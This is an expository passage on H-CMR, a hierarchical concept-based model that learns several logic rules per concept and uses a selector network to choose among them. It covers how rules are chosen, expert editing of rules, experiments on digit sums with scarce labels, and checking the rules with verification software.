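A fixed graph also can't express links that depend on context, such as the one between white fur and the arctic fox. The Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR) addresses this by learning several rules for each concept and choosing among them for each picture (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*).

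A neural network first predicts a few starting concepts directly from the picture. H-CMR derives the others from rules such as "the throat is black if the upperparts are black and the throat is not yellow". In each rule, every other concept has one of three roles: it must be true, it must be false, or it is irrelevant. A learned order among the concepts prevents cycles. A second network, the selector, looks at the parent concepts and at further information from the picture and gives each rule a probability. The score for concept i is then

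P(cᵢ = 1) = Σₖ P(rule k is selected) × (1 if rule k holds, 0 if not).

The parent concepts enter the rules as 0 or 1, which prevents leakage through their exact values.

One of the rules that H-CMR learned for birds makes the throat black if it isn't yellow. Debot and colleagues read this as mutual exclusion, but the rule is stronger than that, since it also makes a white throat black. It works only if the selector gives it a low probability for white-throated birds. Suppose a second rule predicts a black throat only if the upperparts are black, and the bird has a white throat and white upperparts. The first rule predicts a black throat and the second doesn't. If the selector gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the score for a black throat is 0.1, which is correctly low.

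A weakness of H-CMR is that a user can follow the selected rule step by step but can't see why the selector chose it. When one rule holds and another doesn't, that choice decides the answer, and the selector can produce any score between 0 and 1 by shifting its probabilities. Debot and colleagues prove that, with at least two rules per concept, H-CMR can match the flexibility of an ordinary neural network.

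H-CMR appeals to experts mainly because they can add what they know and leave the rest to training. They can forbid one concept from influencing another, choose which concepts the network predicts directly, fix a concept's role in a rule, or write whole rules. A rule is more expressive than a mask because it states how the parents determine the concept.

Debot and colleagues tested such edits on pairs of handwritten digits, with the digits and their sums as concepts. They gave the model rules that define 18 concepts in terms of ten others and made it predict those ten directly from the pictures. They then removed more and more of the concept labels from the training data. The model with the expert rules stayed highly accurate with few labels, while the model without them needed more. When the model predicts the ten concepts correctly, the rules supply the other 18. A label for one of the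 18 also helps train the ten, because the training signal passes back through the rule.

This agrees with the results for semantic loss and for Konstantinov and Utkin's networks, where rules also helped most when labels were scarce. Addition is a favourable test because its rules have no exceptions. An expert's rules about birds or lungs usually have some, and a wrong rule would pass a wrong training signal back to the concepts it depends on.

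Learning the remaining rules saves the expert from answering 12,432 questions about CUB's 112 concepts, but with five rules per concept, she has up to 560 rules to read if she wants to check the model. Debot and colleagues point out that, because the rules are ordinary logic, standard verification software can do part of the checking. It can test whether the rules guarantee a given statement, for example that the model never predicts both black and white wings for the same bird, whichever rules the selector chooses. Learning the rules also takes training time that grows with the square of the number of concepts.
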